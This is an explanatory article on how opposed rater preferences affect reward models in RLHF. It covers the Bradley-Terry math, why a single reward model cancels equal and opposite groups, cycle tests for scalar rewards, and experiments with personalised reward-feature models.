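# Opposed Rater Preferences and the Limits of a Single Reward Model

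## What does it mean for raters' preferences to point in opposite directions?

Companies train language models partly on people's opinions of the models' output. A rater, who may be a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The company collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a numerical score meant to predict what people prefer. Further training then pushes the language model toward responses with high scores.

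Developers usually discard the raters' identities and fit one function, called a reward model, to everyone's choices. This is reasonable when raters want roughly the same things, but it works poorly when some raters like exactly what others dislike. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response to a casual one and another who prefers the casual one, where a single score averages the two judgments and satisfies neither user. How much this matters depends on how opposed people's preferences are, and "opposed" can be defined using the mathematics of reward models.

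### From comparisons to a trained model

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. First, the developer takes a model already trained to predict text and fine-tunes it on good responses written by people. Raters then compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model (called the "policy" in that field) so that its responses receive more reward.

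Their running example of a comparison comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A rater asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking, since political positions can change. The rater preferred the longer answer. The comparison records the choice but not the reason for it, which may have been the up-to-date name, the extra detail or the caution.

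The last stage includes a brake. A reward model is an imperfect guide, and a policy that chases its score without limit can drift into responses that exploit its mistakes. The policy therefore maximises

average reward − τ × (KL divergence from the reference model)

The reference model is typically the language model as it was after fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from the reference model's, and the number τ sets how large the penalty is for moving.

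To get from choices to scores, the developer also needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the chance that a rater prefers y to another response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. As Liu and colleagues point out, this determines only the differences between rewards, because adding ten points to every response's reward leaves every probability unchanged.

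### Reward features and reward vectors

So far the formula has no place for individual raters. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make room for them by writing each rater's reward as a weighted sum:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of reward features, numerical properties of the response, such as its length or its share of adjectives, that are the same for all raters. Each rater h has a reward vector w_h, a list of positive or negative weights, one for each feature. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater's choice then depends only on w_h · δ, where δ is the difference between the two responses' features. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes common features with separate weights for each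 user as the standard representation in work on personalisation. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) similarly represents preferences as directions in a plane whose axes are helpfulness and verbosity.

The weighted sum can describe more preferences than it seems to, because a feature can be any function of the text, including one that a neural network has learned. For example, no single weight on length can describe a rater who likes very short and very long responses and dislikes medium-length ones, but adding a second feature, distance from medium length, makes this possible.

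In this example, four raters judge responses on two features, length and formality. Ann and Ben both have the reward vector (1, 1), so they like long, formal responses. Cara's vector, (1, −1), is at right angles to theirs, and she likes long, casual responses. Dan's vector, (−1, −1), is the exact opposite of Ann and Ben's, and he likes short, casual responses. The table shows how likely each rater is to pick y over y′ for four pairs of responses.

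| How y differs from y′ | Ann and Ben | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 longer, 1 more formal | 95% | 73% | 5% |
| 1 longer, 2 more formal | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| 2 longer, 1 less formal | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| 1 longer, 2 less formal | 27% | 95% | 73% |

In the top row, y scores 2 + 1 = 3 higher than the other response for Ann, 2 − 1 = 1 higher for Cara, and 3 lower for Dan. Ann and Cara favor the same response in two of the four rows, where the responses differ more in length than in formality. Ann and Dan never favor the same response because their reward vectors point in opposite directions, which makes them opposed raters. Their percentages add up to 100 in every row.

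A vector's direction represents what the rater likes, and its length represents how reliably the rater's choices follow those preferences. If Ann's weights were (5, 5), she would still rank every pair the same way, but a 73% chance of choosing one response over another would rise to more than 99%.

### How often two raters disagree

Suppose that raters make no errors and always pick the response with the higher reward. Then only the sign of w · δ matters. Picture δ as an arrow from the origin of a plane, with length on one axis and formality on the other. The differences that leave a rater indifferent form a line through the origin, at right angles to the reward vector. On one side of the line the rater picks y, on the other y′. Two raters have two such lines, which cross at the same angle θ as their vectors, and the raters disagree when the arrow lands in either of the two opposite wedges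 that the lines cut out. Each wedge is θ degrees wide. If the arrows fall evenly in all directions, the share of pairs on which the raters disagree is

2θ / 360 = θ / 180

The rule gives 33% at 60 degrees, 50% at 90 degrees (Ann and Cara), and 100% at 180 degrees (Ann and Dan). It also holds with more features, because any two reward vectors lie in a common plane, and the component of δ perpendicular to that plane adds nothing to either inner product.

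The rule linking angle to disagreement rate depends on the data points being spread evenly in all directions. A noiseless rater is a linear classifier, and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, notes that the rate at which two such classifiers disagree depends only on how the directions of the data points are distributed. In real text those directions bunch together because features are correlated. Suppose longer responses also tend to be more formal, and the differences in length and formality within a pair follow a normal distribution with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8. A rater who cares only about length and a rater who cares only about formality have vectors 90 degrees apart, yet they disagree on about 20% of pairs instead of 50%. Whitening the data, which means transforming them until they spread evenly and adjusting the vectors to match,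 restores the rule. The adjusted angle between these two raters' vectors is about 37 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.8.

Barreto and colleagues simulated four raters on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each rater cared about only one of these features, so every pair of preference vectors was at right angles. If the features were independent, all four raters would agree about 12.5% of the time, as often as four tossed coins land alike. They agreed on 54% of the examples. The labelling rule may explain some of this agreement, because it recorded a win for one response only if that response scored strictly higher, so a tie counted as a vote for the other. But helpful answers also tend to be truthful, so a rater who looks only for helpfulness will mostly pick truthful answers anyway.

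Correlation can also increase disagreement. Completeness and brevity tend to trade off, and if their correlation is −0.8, a rater who cares only about completeness and one who cares only about brevity disagree on about 80% of pairs, even though neither dislikes the quality the other wants.

Exact opposition does not depend on how the features correlate. If one rater's vector is the negative of another's, their inner products have opposite signs for every pair of responses that differ in reward. Exact opposition does not depend on units either, whereas measuring length in characters instead of words would change the angle between Ann's and Cara's vectors. Angles are even more arbitrary when a network has learned the features. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fit a common set of features along with weights for each user. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*,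 they show that any invertible remixing of the features, with a compensating change in the weights, leaves every prediction the same. An angle of 70 degrees between two users' fitted weights therefore means little by itself, although an angle of 180 degrees stays the same under every such remixing.

### Four sources of a split vote

Developers see raters' votes but never their reward vectors. If ten raters compare a long, formal explanation of vaccines with a short, casual one and split five to five, at least four different situations could have produced that tally.

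Five of the raters may share Ann's tastes while the other five share Dan's, which are the opposite. Then no change in length or formality can please all ten, because any change that one group likes will displease the other.

Or they may have different priorities. All ten want an explanation that is both thorough and quick to read, but five care more about thoroughness and five about speed. A response that did better on both counts would win all ten votes. In terms of vectors, raters who reward the same features in different proportions are never more than 90 degrees apart, so under the angle rule they disagree on at most half of all pairs. (Completeness and brevity show how a trade-off between features can break that limit.)

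A third possibility is random error. The raters have the same tastes but find the two explanations about equally good, so each choice is close to a coin toss and many of them would switch if asked again a week later. In the third row of the table, Ann and Ben each pick y 73% of the time, so their votes on that pair differ 39% of the time, while Ann's and Dan's differ 61% of the time. One vote from each person is therefore weak evidence about which case it is.

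Finally, the raters may have followed different instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a dataset that Anthropic published for training chatbots. Raters had to prefer helpful and honest responses in one part of the dataset, and responses that did not go along with harmful requests in the other. The same person could vote for a detailed answer to a harmful request under the first instruction and for a refusal under the second, and these votes would look like those of opposed raters even though only the instructions differed.

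Siththaranjan and colleagues call all of these "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's judgment but is not given to the reward model as input. Their formal model represents a person's taste, the instruction in force and a momentary slip as an unseen variable. The pooled preference, which is the share of raters who choose one response over the other, averages over that variable. A taste stays with the rater from one comparison to the next and a slip does not, but averaging anonymous votes removes that difference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split is consistent with like-minded but erratic raters, two stable camps, or raters who have no preference and choose at random because the form requires a choice.

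### Shared and opposed components

Complete opposition is a special case, and it is rare when there are many features. Barreto and colleagues also simulated users who either like (weight 1) or dislike (weight −1) each of thirteen features. If a fair coin decides every sign, the chance that a second user is the exact opposite of the first is 1 in 8,192. Most pairs of users agree on some features and disagree on others, and it helps to be able to tell which are which.

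Any two reward vectors w₁ and w₂ split into a shared component s and an opposed component d:

s = (w₁ + w₂) / 2 and d = (w₁ − w₂) / 2, so that w₁ = s + d and w₂ = s − d

For two of the thirteen-feature users, s contains the features on which their signs match, and d contains the features on which their signs differ. Ann and Cara have s = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1) because both like length but they have opposite preferences on formality. For Ann and Ben, d is zero, and for Ann and Dan, s is zero. When two users' vectors are equally long, the ratio of d's length to s's length is the tangent of half the angle between the users' vectors. This ratio is 0.58 at 60 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 180 degrees.

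The split also shows which comparisons reveal a conflict. One rater prefers y by s · δ + d · δ and the other by s · δ − d · δ, so noiseless raters disagree exactly when the opposed part is larger than the shared part, |d · δ| > |s · δ|. Two people with strongly opposed preferences on formality may rarely disagree if the responses they compare differ mainly in something they both value. The angle rule can be inaccurate for the same reason when features are correlated.

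The formula can mislead when the two vectors differ in length. If Dan's weights were (−3, −3), he and Ann would still disagree about everything, but the formula would give a shared component of s = (−1, −1). This component appears only because Dan's choices follow his taste more reliably than Ann's follow hers. Scaling both vectors to the same length first removes it.

Eldagla and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole population, writing each user's weights as a population term plus a personal deviation. They let the weights take either sign, which is essential for opposed raters. LoRe, the earlier method they build on, requires weights that are zero or more and sum to one, so with a single learned feature it gives every user the same ranking of responses. On simulated users, who often wanted opposite things, it predicted 51% of choices correctly, no better than chance, while the version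 with signed weights reached 89%. LoRe did as well once it had two features, because the second can be the first with its sign reversed.

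## What does a single reward model learn from opposed raters?

Suppose half of the comparisons in a dataset come from people who, like Ann, prefer long, formal responses, and the other half from people who, like Dan, prefer short, casual ones. The developer removes the raters' names and fits one reward model to all the comparisons. A few lines of algebra show what the model learns.

### Two equal groups

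Let w be the reward vector of Ann's group and −w that of Dan's. For any pair of responses, t = w · δ is the reward gap for Ann, and the gap for Dan is −t. The pooled preference for y is then

½ σ(t) + ½ σ(−t) = ½

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The gap t has dropped out, so the split is even however strongly the two groups disagree.

The developer fits the reward model by minimising its loss, which for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scores y above y′ by g, its average loss on that pair is

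L(g) = −½ ln σ(g) − ½ ln σ(−g)

This loss is lowest at g = 0, where it equals ln 2, or 0.693. A gap of 1 in either direction raises it to 0.81, and a gap of 3 raises it to 1.55. The same holds for every pair, so the best possible reward model gives all responses to a prompt the same score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that the fitted reward is unique apart from an added constant, as long as every response wins at least one comparison against every other. No equally good fit would therefore rank the responses. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons. For Ann and Dan, this user is indifferent between all responses to a prompt.

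Training reaches this point by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − σ(t) when averaged over Ann's choices and σ(g) − σ(−t) when averaged over Dan's. For a model that starts at g = 0 and a pair with t = 3, the slopes are −0.45 and +0.45, so they cancel. Each slope affects a given network parameter in proportion to the rate at which g changes with that parameter. This rate is the same for Ann's comparisons and Dan's, because both concern the same two responses, so the cancellation holds for every parameter in a network of any size. If g is not zero, the two slopes add up to 2σ(g) − 1, which has the same sign as g, so the next step moves g back toward zero.

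Every scoring function, including the constant model, has an accuracy of 50% on the pooled data. A perfect copy of Ann's reward vector would predict 95% of her group's choices on pairs with a gap of 3 and 5% of Dan's group's, which averages to 50%. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the constant model from a perfect model of half the raters. The loss can, since it is 0.693 for the constant model and 1.55 for the copy of Ann's vector. A model given each rater's group could reach a loss of 0.19 on the same pairs.

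In a real dataset, the opposed preferences cancel less exactly. Often only one person rates each pair, so each recorded choice amounts to a coin toss. A large network can memorise these choices and bring its training loss below 0.693, but this doesn't improve its predictions on new pairs.

The next stage of training turns the reward into a policy. The policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty has a known form, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, take as their starting point:

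π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If r is a constant c, the factor exp(c / τ) multiplies every response's probability equally and Z(x) cancels it, so π = π_ref. The developer has paid for thousands of comparisons and a round of reinforcement learning and still has the reference model. With finite data the fitted reward won't be perfectly flat, and a small τ will amplify the accidental differences that remain. The same problem affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implied reward is τ ln(π / π_ref), and if that is flat, the model is again unchanged.

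The two groups' preferences cancel exactly only if both groups contribute equally many comparisons and follow their tastes equally reliably, which equal group sizes don't guarantee. If Dan's weights were (−3, −3), the pooled preference on a pair with t = 1 would be 39%, and his side would win. At t = 3 it would rise to 48%, because both groups would almost always pick their favorite and Dan's extra reliability would hardly matter.

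### Unequal groups

Now let a share p of the comparisons come from Ann's group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that minimising the usual loss fits the weighted average of the groups' preferences, with each group's share of the feedback as its weight. (They go on to derive a lower bound on how badly this serves a small group.) For opposed groups the average is

P = p σ(t) + (1 − p) σ(−t)

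If p is above one half, P rises with t but never exceeds p. With p = 0.8, the pooled preference can't exceed 80% even if every rater in the larger group always chooses y. This ceiling is a problem for a model based on differences in reward.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pooled preference P corresponds to a reward gap of ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of P. For example, responses A, B and C might have rewards of 0, 2 and 4 for the larger group and 0, −2 and −4 for the smaller one, with p = 0.8.

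| Pair | Gap for the larger group | Pooled preference | Log-odds | Prediction of the best single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 2 | 0.728 | 0.99 | 0.688 |
| C over B | 2 | 0.728 | 0.99 | 0.688 |
| C over A | 4 | 0.789 | 1.32 | 0.830 |

The differences between scores have to add up. If B is 0.99 above A and C is 0.99 above B, then C must be 1.97 above A (summed before rounding), but the comparisons between A and C imply a difference of 1.32. No three scores can fit all three rows, and collecting more comparisons would only measure the contradiction more precisely.

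The example is one case of a general result. Shirali and colleagues prove that there are mixtures of Bradley-Terry models that no single Bradley-Terry model can represent. They multiply the three win rates around a cycle, A over B, B over C and C over A, and then do the same in the opposite direction. The two products are equal in any Bradley-Terry model, but they differ when two equally sized groups with rewards of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4) for three responses are mixed. These groups rank the responses identically and differ only in how much they like the third, so the failure doesn't require opposition. Opposition makes the mismatch much larger, with the products differing by a factor of 1.9 in the table above, compared with about 3% in their example.

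*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) turns the same idea into an exact test. A scalar reward that reproduces the choice rates exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. The cycle from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.99 + 0.99 − 1.32, or about 0.65, so no scalar reward reproduces these rates.

Some mixtures pass, including two equal and opposite groups, where every log-odds is zero and a constant reward fits perfectly. A dataset with only two responses to each prompt always passes because it contains no cycles. Mixtures with small gaps nearly pass. With gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 in place of 2 and 4, the required sum is 0.239 and the observed log-odds is 0.238. This is because the contradiction comes from the logistic curve's curvature, and the curve is almost straight near zero.

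Fitting produces a reward model even if the developer never runs the test. Xing shows that when preferences are weak, this model is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the log-odds, with weights that depend on how often each pair appears. In the example, if all pairs are equally common, the best fit gives neighboring responses rewards that are 0.79 apart. This understates the preference between neighbors and overstates the preference for C over A. The model predicts that C is preferred to A 83% of the time, which is higher than any pooled preference this population could produce.

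This misfit matters very little in the example. The best single reward model has an average loss of 0.566. A lookup table that stored the correct pooled preference for each pair, without using scores, would have a loss of 0.562, and a model that knew each rater's group would have a loss of 0.274. Nearly all of the extra loss therefore comes from discarding the raters' identities, and hardly any from requiring preferences to fit on one scale. Replacing scores with a more flexible model of pairwise preferences would reduce the loss by at most 0.004. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also proves a lower bound on the loss of any single Bradley-Terry model trained on a mixture of groups, however rich the class of reward functions.

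The misfit can matter more for rankings. Xing gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A narrowly wins both of its comparisons, but the fitted reward ranks B first because B's large majority over C lifts its score above A's. Xing attributes such numbers to uneven attention, meaning that raters notice some differences between responses more easily than others. A mixture of tastes could also produce them. The pooled percentages would be the same if 60% of raters firmly ranked the responses A, B, C, another 28% ranked them B, C, A, and the remaining 12% ranked them C, B, A.

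Two exactly opposed and equally reliable groups can't produce this reversal. The higher a response's reward for the larger group, the more often it wins against any given rival, and the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate (the Borda count). The single model therefore learns the larger group's ranking, but with narrower gaps between rewards. The narrower gaps give the smaller group limited protection. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and τ = 1, a policy trained on the single model produces C 60% of the time, compared with 87% for a policy trained on the larger group's own rewards. If the developer lowers τ to 0.25, the single model's policy produces C 96% of the time.

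Xing also ran the cycle test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and found more cyclic patterns than sampling noise would explain. At least one large collection of real votes therefore doesn't fit a single scale. But this doesn't show that Arena's visitors have opposed preferences, because uneven attention and mixed tastes also produce such patterns in pooled votes.

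### Preferences that both groups share

Imagine now that both groups like accurate answers equally well, but one wants them formal and the other wants them casual. In terms of shared and opposed components, the groups' reward vectors are s + d and s − d. For a given pair of responses, let a = s · δ be the shared gap, which here comes from accuracy, and let b = d · δ be the opposed gap, which comes from formality. If the groups are of equal size, the pooled preference and its log-odds are

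P = ½ σ(a + b) + ½ σ(a − b)

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln[(e^a + cosh b) / (e^(−a) + cosh b)], where cosh b = (e^b + e^(−b)) / 2

The log-odds always have the same sign as a, so the more accurate response still wins the pooled vote. But cosh b grows quickly with the opposed gap, and once it is much larger than the other terms, the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to zero. The next table shows this effect for a shared gap of 1.

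| Opposed gap b | Pooled preference for the more accurate response | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.03 |

With an opposed gap of 3, one group's total gap is 4 and the other's is −2. The first group picks the accurate response 98% of the time, and a somewhat smaller gap would barely lower that rate because the group's choices are already close to certain. The second group picks it 12% of the time, up from the 5% expected if accuracy didn't matter to them, but formality still decides most of their choices. A difference in accuracy therefore has little effect on either group's votes.

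This weakening also reduces how far training shifts the policy toward the accurate response. With τ = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the accurate response over the other by 2.7, while a gap of 0.20 multiplies them by only 1.2. The developer could compensate by lowering τ, but that would also amplify every other gap in the reward model, including erroneous ones.

The strength of the learned preference also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Suppose the more accurate response always has a shared gap of 1. In half of the pairs, the two responses are equally formal. In the other half, the opposed gap is 3, and the accurate response is as likely to be the formal one as the casual one. A model that scores responses on a weighted sum of accuracy and formality will then learn a gap of 0.58 for accuracy. With the same raters, a larger share of equally formal pairs would move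 that number toward 1, and a smaller share would move it toward 0.20.

Shirali and colleagues trace the problem to when the averaging happens. The pooled preference is the average of the raters' logistic functions, but a single reward model applies the logistic function to an average reward gap. They correct for the difference with a standard approximation that adds a term proportional to the variance of the reward gap across raters. When the average gap is positive, this term lowers the prediction toward 50%. For a shared gap of 1 and an opposed gap of 1, the approximation predicts 68.6%, close to the true 69.0%. If the opposed gap is 3 instead, it predicts 32%, which is on the wrong side of 50%. It fails there because it assumes that raters differ only moderately.

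If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with its reward, gaps of +3 and −3 would cancel and the votes would fully reflect the shared gap of 1. Gölz and colleagues point to an earlier linear model of voting, in which each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility for that person, so the vote totals are an unbiased estimate of total utility. The logistic function is not linear, so votes no longer give an unbiased estimate of average utility.

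A better calculation can't recover the shared gap from pooled votes either. In one proof, Shirali and colleagues use two equal groups that choose y with probabilities 2/3 + u and 2/3 − u. The pooled preference for y is 67% for any u, but the average reward gap, which equals the shared gap when the groups are equal, is 0.69 when u is 0 and 1.41 when u is 0.3. They prove that no method can reliably use anonymous comparisons to learn even how responses rank by average reward.

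### Choosing a response before or after meeting the user

Barreto and colleagues describe how this affects the model's users. Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A developer who can't tell users apart could have the model always give the more popular answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. Or the model could pick at random in proportion to popularity, which leaves everyone unhappy about half of the time. The random policy spreads the disappointment more evenly, but the overall chance that a user gets their preferred answer falls from 51% to 50.02%.

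They generalise this into a game. In each round a player picks one of two responses, y or y′. Chance then draws a user h, who prefers y with probability z(h), and the player wins if the user prefers the chosen response. Since the player has to choose before seeing the user, the best strategy is to pick whichever response is more popular overall, and the expected win rate is max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E denotes the average over users. In the second version of the game the player sees the user first. The best strategy is then to pick whichever response this user is more likely to prefer, and the expected win rate is E[max(z, 1 − z)]. The two are related by

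E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

For each user, max(z, 1 − z) is at least z and at least 1 − z. Averaging over users preserves both inequalities, so E[max(z, 1 − z)] is at least the larger of E[z] and 1 − E[z]. Seeing the user first therefore cannot lower the expected win rate in any population.

For two opposed groups, if the larger has share p and the reward gap is t in either direction, the gain is (1 − p)(2σ(|t|) − 1). With two equal groups and a gap of 3, the win rate rises from 50% to 95%. With an 80/20 split and a gap of 2, it rises from 73% to 88%. The gain grows with the smaller group's share and with how reliably people follow their tastes.

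The inequality assumes that the player knows z(h) exactly. A reward model has to estimate it, often from only a few comparisons, and a model that assigns a user to the wrong group can do worse than one that gives everyone the popular answer.

Seeing which user is asking doesn't raise the win rate when no user prefers the less popular response, even if the users' tastes differ. Ann's and Cara's vectors are at right angles, but both users prefer a response that is 2 units longer and 1 unit more formal, with probabilities of 95% and 73%, so the player should pick it for either of them. For a response that is 1 unit longer and 2 units more formal, the probabilities are 95% and 27%, and seeing the user raises the win rate from 61% to 84%.

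The condition is stricter for the loss. Barreto and colleagues note that when all users share the same preferences, a model that tells them apart can't achieve a lower loss than one that doesn't. Users who favor the same option to different degrees don't meet that condition. On the pair where Ann and Cara agree, knowing which of them is choosing lowers the best possible loss from 0.44 to 0.39, even though the player's choice stays the same.

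## What happened when reward models were trained on opposed raters?

In theory, a single reward model fitted to equal and opposite groups predicts their choices no better than a coin toss. Actual training differs from this ideal case because the network starts from a pretrained language model, the data are finite and few raters are exact opposites. Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained reward models on simulated raters whose reward vectors they chose. They did this for a March 2025 version of their paper and again, with quite different raters, for the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

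### One reward vector per rater

Both versions compare a single reward model with an adaptive design called a reward-feature model. An ordinary reward model is a language model whose final layer produces one number, the score. Barreto and colleagues replace that layer with one that produces d numbers, called reward features. Each rater has a reward vector that combines these features into a score. The network learns the features from the raters' choices, each labeled with an anonymous rater number, without the developers specifying what the features should be.

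Training adjusts the features and the reward vectors together to lower the usual loss. For one choice by rater h, the slope of the loss with respect to δ, the difference between the two responses' features, is

(σ(w_h · δ) − z) × w_h

where z is 1 if the rater picked y and 0 if the rater picked y′. Suppose Ann has the reward vector w and picks y, while Dan has −w and picks y′. Ann's slope is (σ(w · δ) − 1) × w. Dan's is σ(−w · δ) × (−w), which is the same quantity. The two choices would have cancelled in a single reward model, but here they push the features in the same direction. Meanwhile Ann's choice moves her reward vector toward δ and Dan's choice moves his away from it, so the vectors separate.

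For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only a new reward vector. Each of the user's comparisons supplies a list of feature differences and a yes-or-no outcome, so this is logistic regression. Its loss has no false minima where gradient descent could get stuck. With 32 features, the developer estimates 32 numbers per user, on top of a two-billion-parameter network that all users share.

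### Liking and disliking the same four qualities

The March 2025 experiments begin with the four qualities that GPT-4 had scored in UltraFeedback. In Scenario 1, 120 simulated raters each cared mostly about one of the four. The single reward model did well because these raters rarely disagree. At least three out of four such raters agreed on 85% of the training examples, including 54% on which all four agreed. A model that always sided with the majority and guessed on ties would match a rater's choice about 85% of the time, so knowing which rater is choosing can add at most 15 points.

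In Scenario 2, Barreto and colleagues drew the reward vectors from around the twelve permutations of (1, −1, 0, 0). Each rater likes one quality, dislikes another and is roughly indifferent to the other two. The permutations form six opposite pairs. For example, one rater wants helpfulness at the expense of honesty, and another wants the reverse.

The single reward model's accuracy fell to chance. Barreto and colleagues also trained models without rater identities and then adapted them to each user, which recovered some of the lost accuracy. The reward-feature model stayed roughly as accurate as in Scenario 1, which makes sense because the two scenarios used the same four qualities and differed only in the weights.

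Most pairs of raters in Scenario 2 are not opposed. Each rater's vector is at 60 degrees to four of the eleven other vectors, 90 degrees to two, 120 degrees to four and 180 degrees to one. The pooled data still cancel because the set contains the negative of every vector in it. A single reward model can therefore fail on a population in which each rater has only a few exact opposites.

But cancellation is also easier in Scenario 2 because the weights in each vector add up to zero, so a response that is equally better on all four qualities gains nothing with any rater. In Scenario 1, the raters agreed so often because good responses tend to be good in all four ways. Scenario 2 removes the reward for being good overall, so the raters' preferences have no shared component that a single reward model could have learned.

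To see how much depends on this, suppose every rater also increases the weight on all four qualities by the same amount. An increase of 0.5 turns (1, −1, 0, 0) into (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The angle rule then gives the share of choices the best single reward model would predict, assuming raters make no errors and the differences in quality are normally distributed with equal spreads.

| Extra weight on every quality | Accuracy if the qualities are uncorrelated | Accuracy if every correlation is 0.5 |
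|---|---|---|
| 0 (Scenario 2) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |

With an extra weight of 1, no rater dislikes any quality, and the raters differ only in their priorities. With 0.25 or 0.5, every rater still dislikes one quality, but the single reward model does much better than chance. So Scenario 2 confirms the prediction for a population with no shared component, and a modest shared component would have changed the result considerably.

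The raters' tastes are also odd. Three of the twelve vectors give truthfulness a weight of −1, so a quarter of the raters prefer the less truthful response, other things being equal. Another quarter dislike helpfulness. A real developer would probably treat such votes as errors or sabotage and would not want a model that serves them. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that real raters' choices would reflect the data-collection instructions as well as their tastes. They recommend instructions that separate disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts.

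Scenario 3 avoids the problem by using features that nobody has to approve of, namely the response's length and how many adjectives, alliterations and words from the prompt it contains. A short program can compute these for any text, whereas GPT-4's scores exist only for the responses already in UltraFeedback. Barreto and colleagues could therefore test the reward models on new text using best-of-n, in which a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The reward-feature model's success rate was 66% for one simulated user, labelled h2. One user's result is weak evidence, but the NeurIPS version repeats the test with hundreds of users.

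### Thirteen features and a dial for disagreement

For the NeurIPS version, Barreto and colleagues replaced the three scenarios with a population whose level of disagreement they could vary. They extended the list of computable features to thirteen, including average sentence length, the share of vowels, the share of adverbs and the share of words that are antonyms of words in the prompt. Every user gives each feature a weight of 1 or −1, and the level of disagreement depends on p, the probability that a user likes any given feature.

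A user who likes k particular features and dislikes the others has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(13 − k). For the user's exact opposite, the exponents are swapped. The two probabilities are equal only if p = 0.5, when all 8,192 possible users are equally likely. At p = 0.7, a user who likes all thirteen features is about 61,000 times as likely as one who dislikes them all.

At p = 0.5, no fixed scoring function can beat 50% on new users, because for every user who agrees with its choice, there is an equally likely user with the opposite preference. Preferences won't cancel exactly in a finite sample of raters. Among 60 raters, perhaps 35 will happen to like adverbs, and a single reward model can learn that. But this doesn't help it predict what the next user will prefer, since that user is as likely to dislike adverbs as to like them.

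Barreto and colleagues trained on 20 to 100 raters and tested on 500 held-out users. As they moved p toward 0.5, the single reward model's accuracy dropped, while the reward-feature model lost almost no accuracy as long as it had at least 32 features. Training on more raters also helped the reward-feature model predict held-out users' choices.

In the standard setting, with 60 raters and p = 0.7, the single reward model predicted 63% of held-out users' choices, which is about what the angle rule predicts. A typical user at p = 0.7 likes nine features and dislikes four, and a model that doesn't know the user can do no better than assume that everyone likes every feature. The cosine of the angle between those two reward vectors is (9 − 4) / 13, or 0.38, which corresponds to 67 degrees and agreement on 63% of pairs. The match is this close partly by luck, since the differences between real responses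 don't spread evenly in all directions.

The reward-feature model's accuracy depended on how many comparisons it had from the new user.

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy of the reward-feature model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 90 | 79% |

With five comparisons or fewer, the adaptive model did worse than the single reward model's 63%, so a developer would do better to start each user on the single model and switch to the adaptive one later. The adaptive model improved surprisingly steeply between five and ten comparisons, reaching 71% ± 2 at ten against the single model's 63% ± 2. That gain is more certain than the result for 30 comparisons, which varied a lot between runs and had a 99% confidence interval from 69% to 84%.

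Barreto and colleagues then tested whether a developer could adapt an existing single reward model to individual users. They froze everything except the model's last layer and refitted that layer to each held-out user with ten comparisons. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 62.9%. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters can't capture the differences between users.

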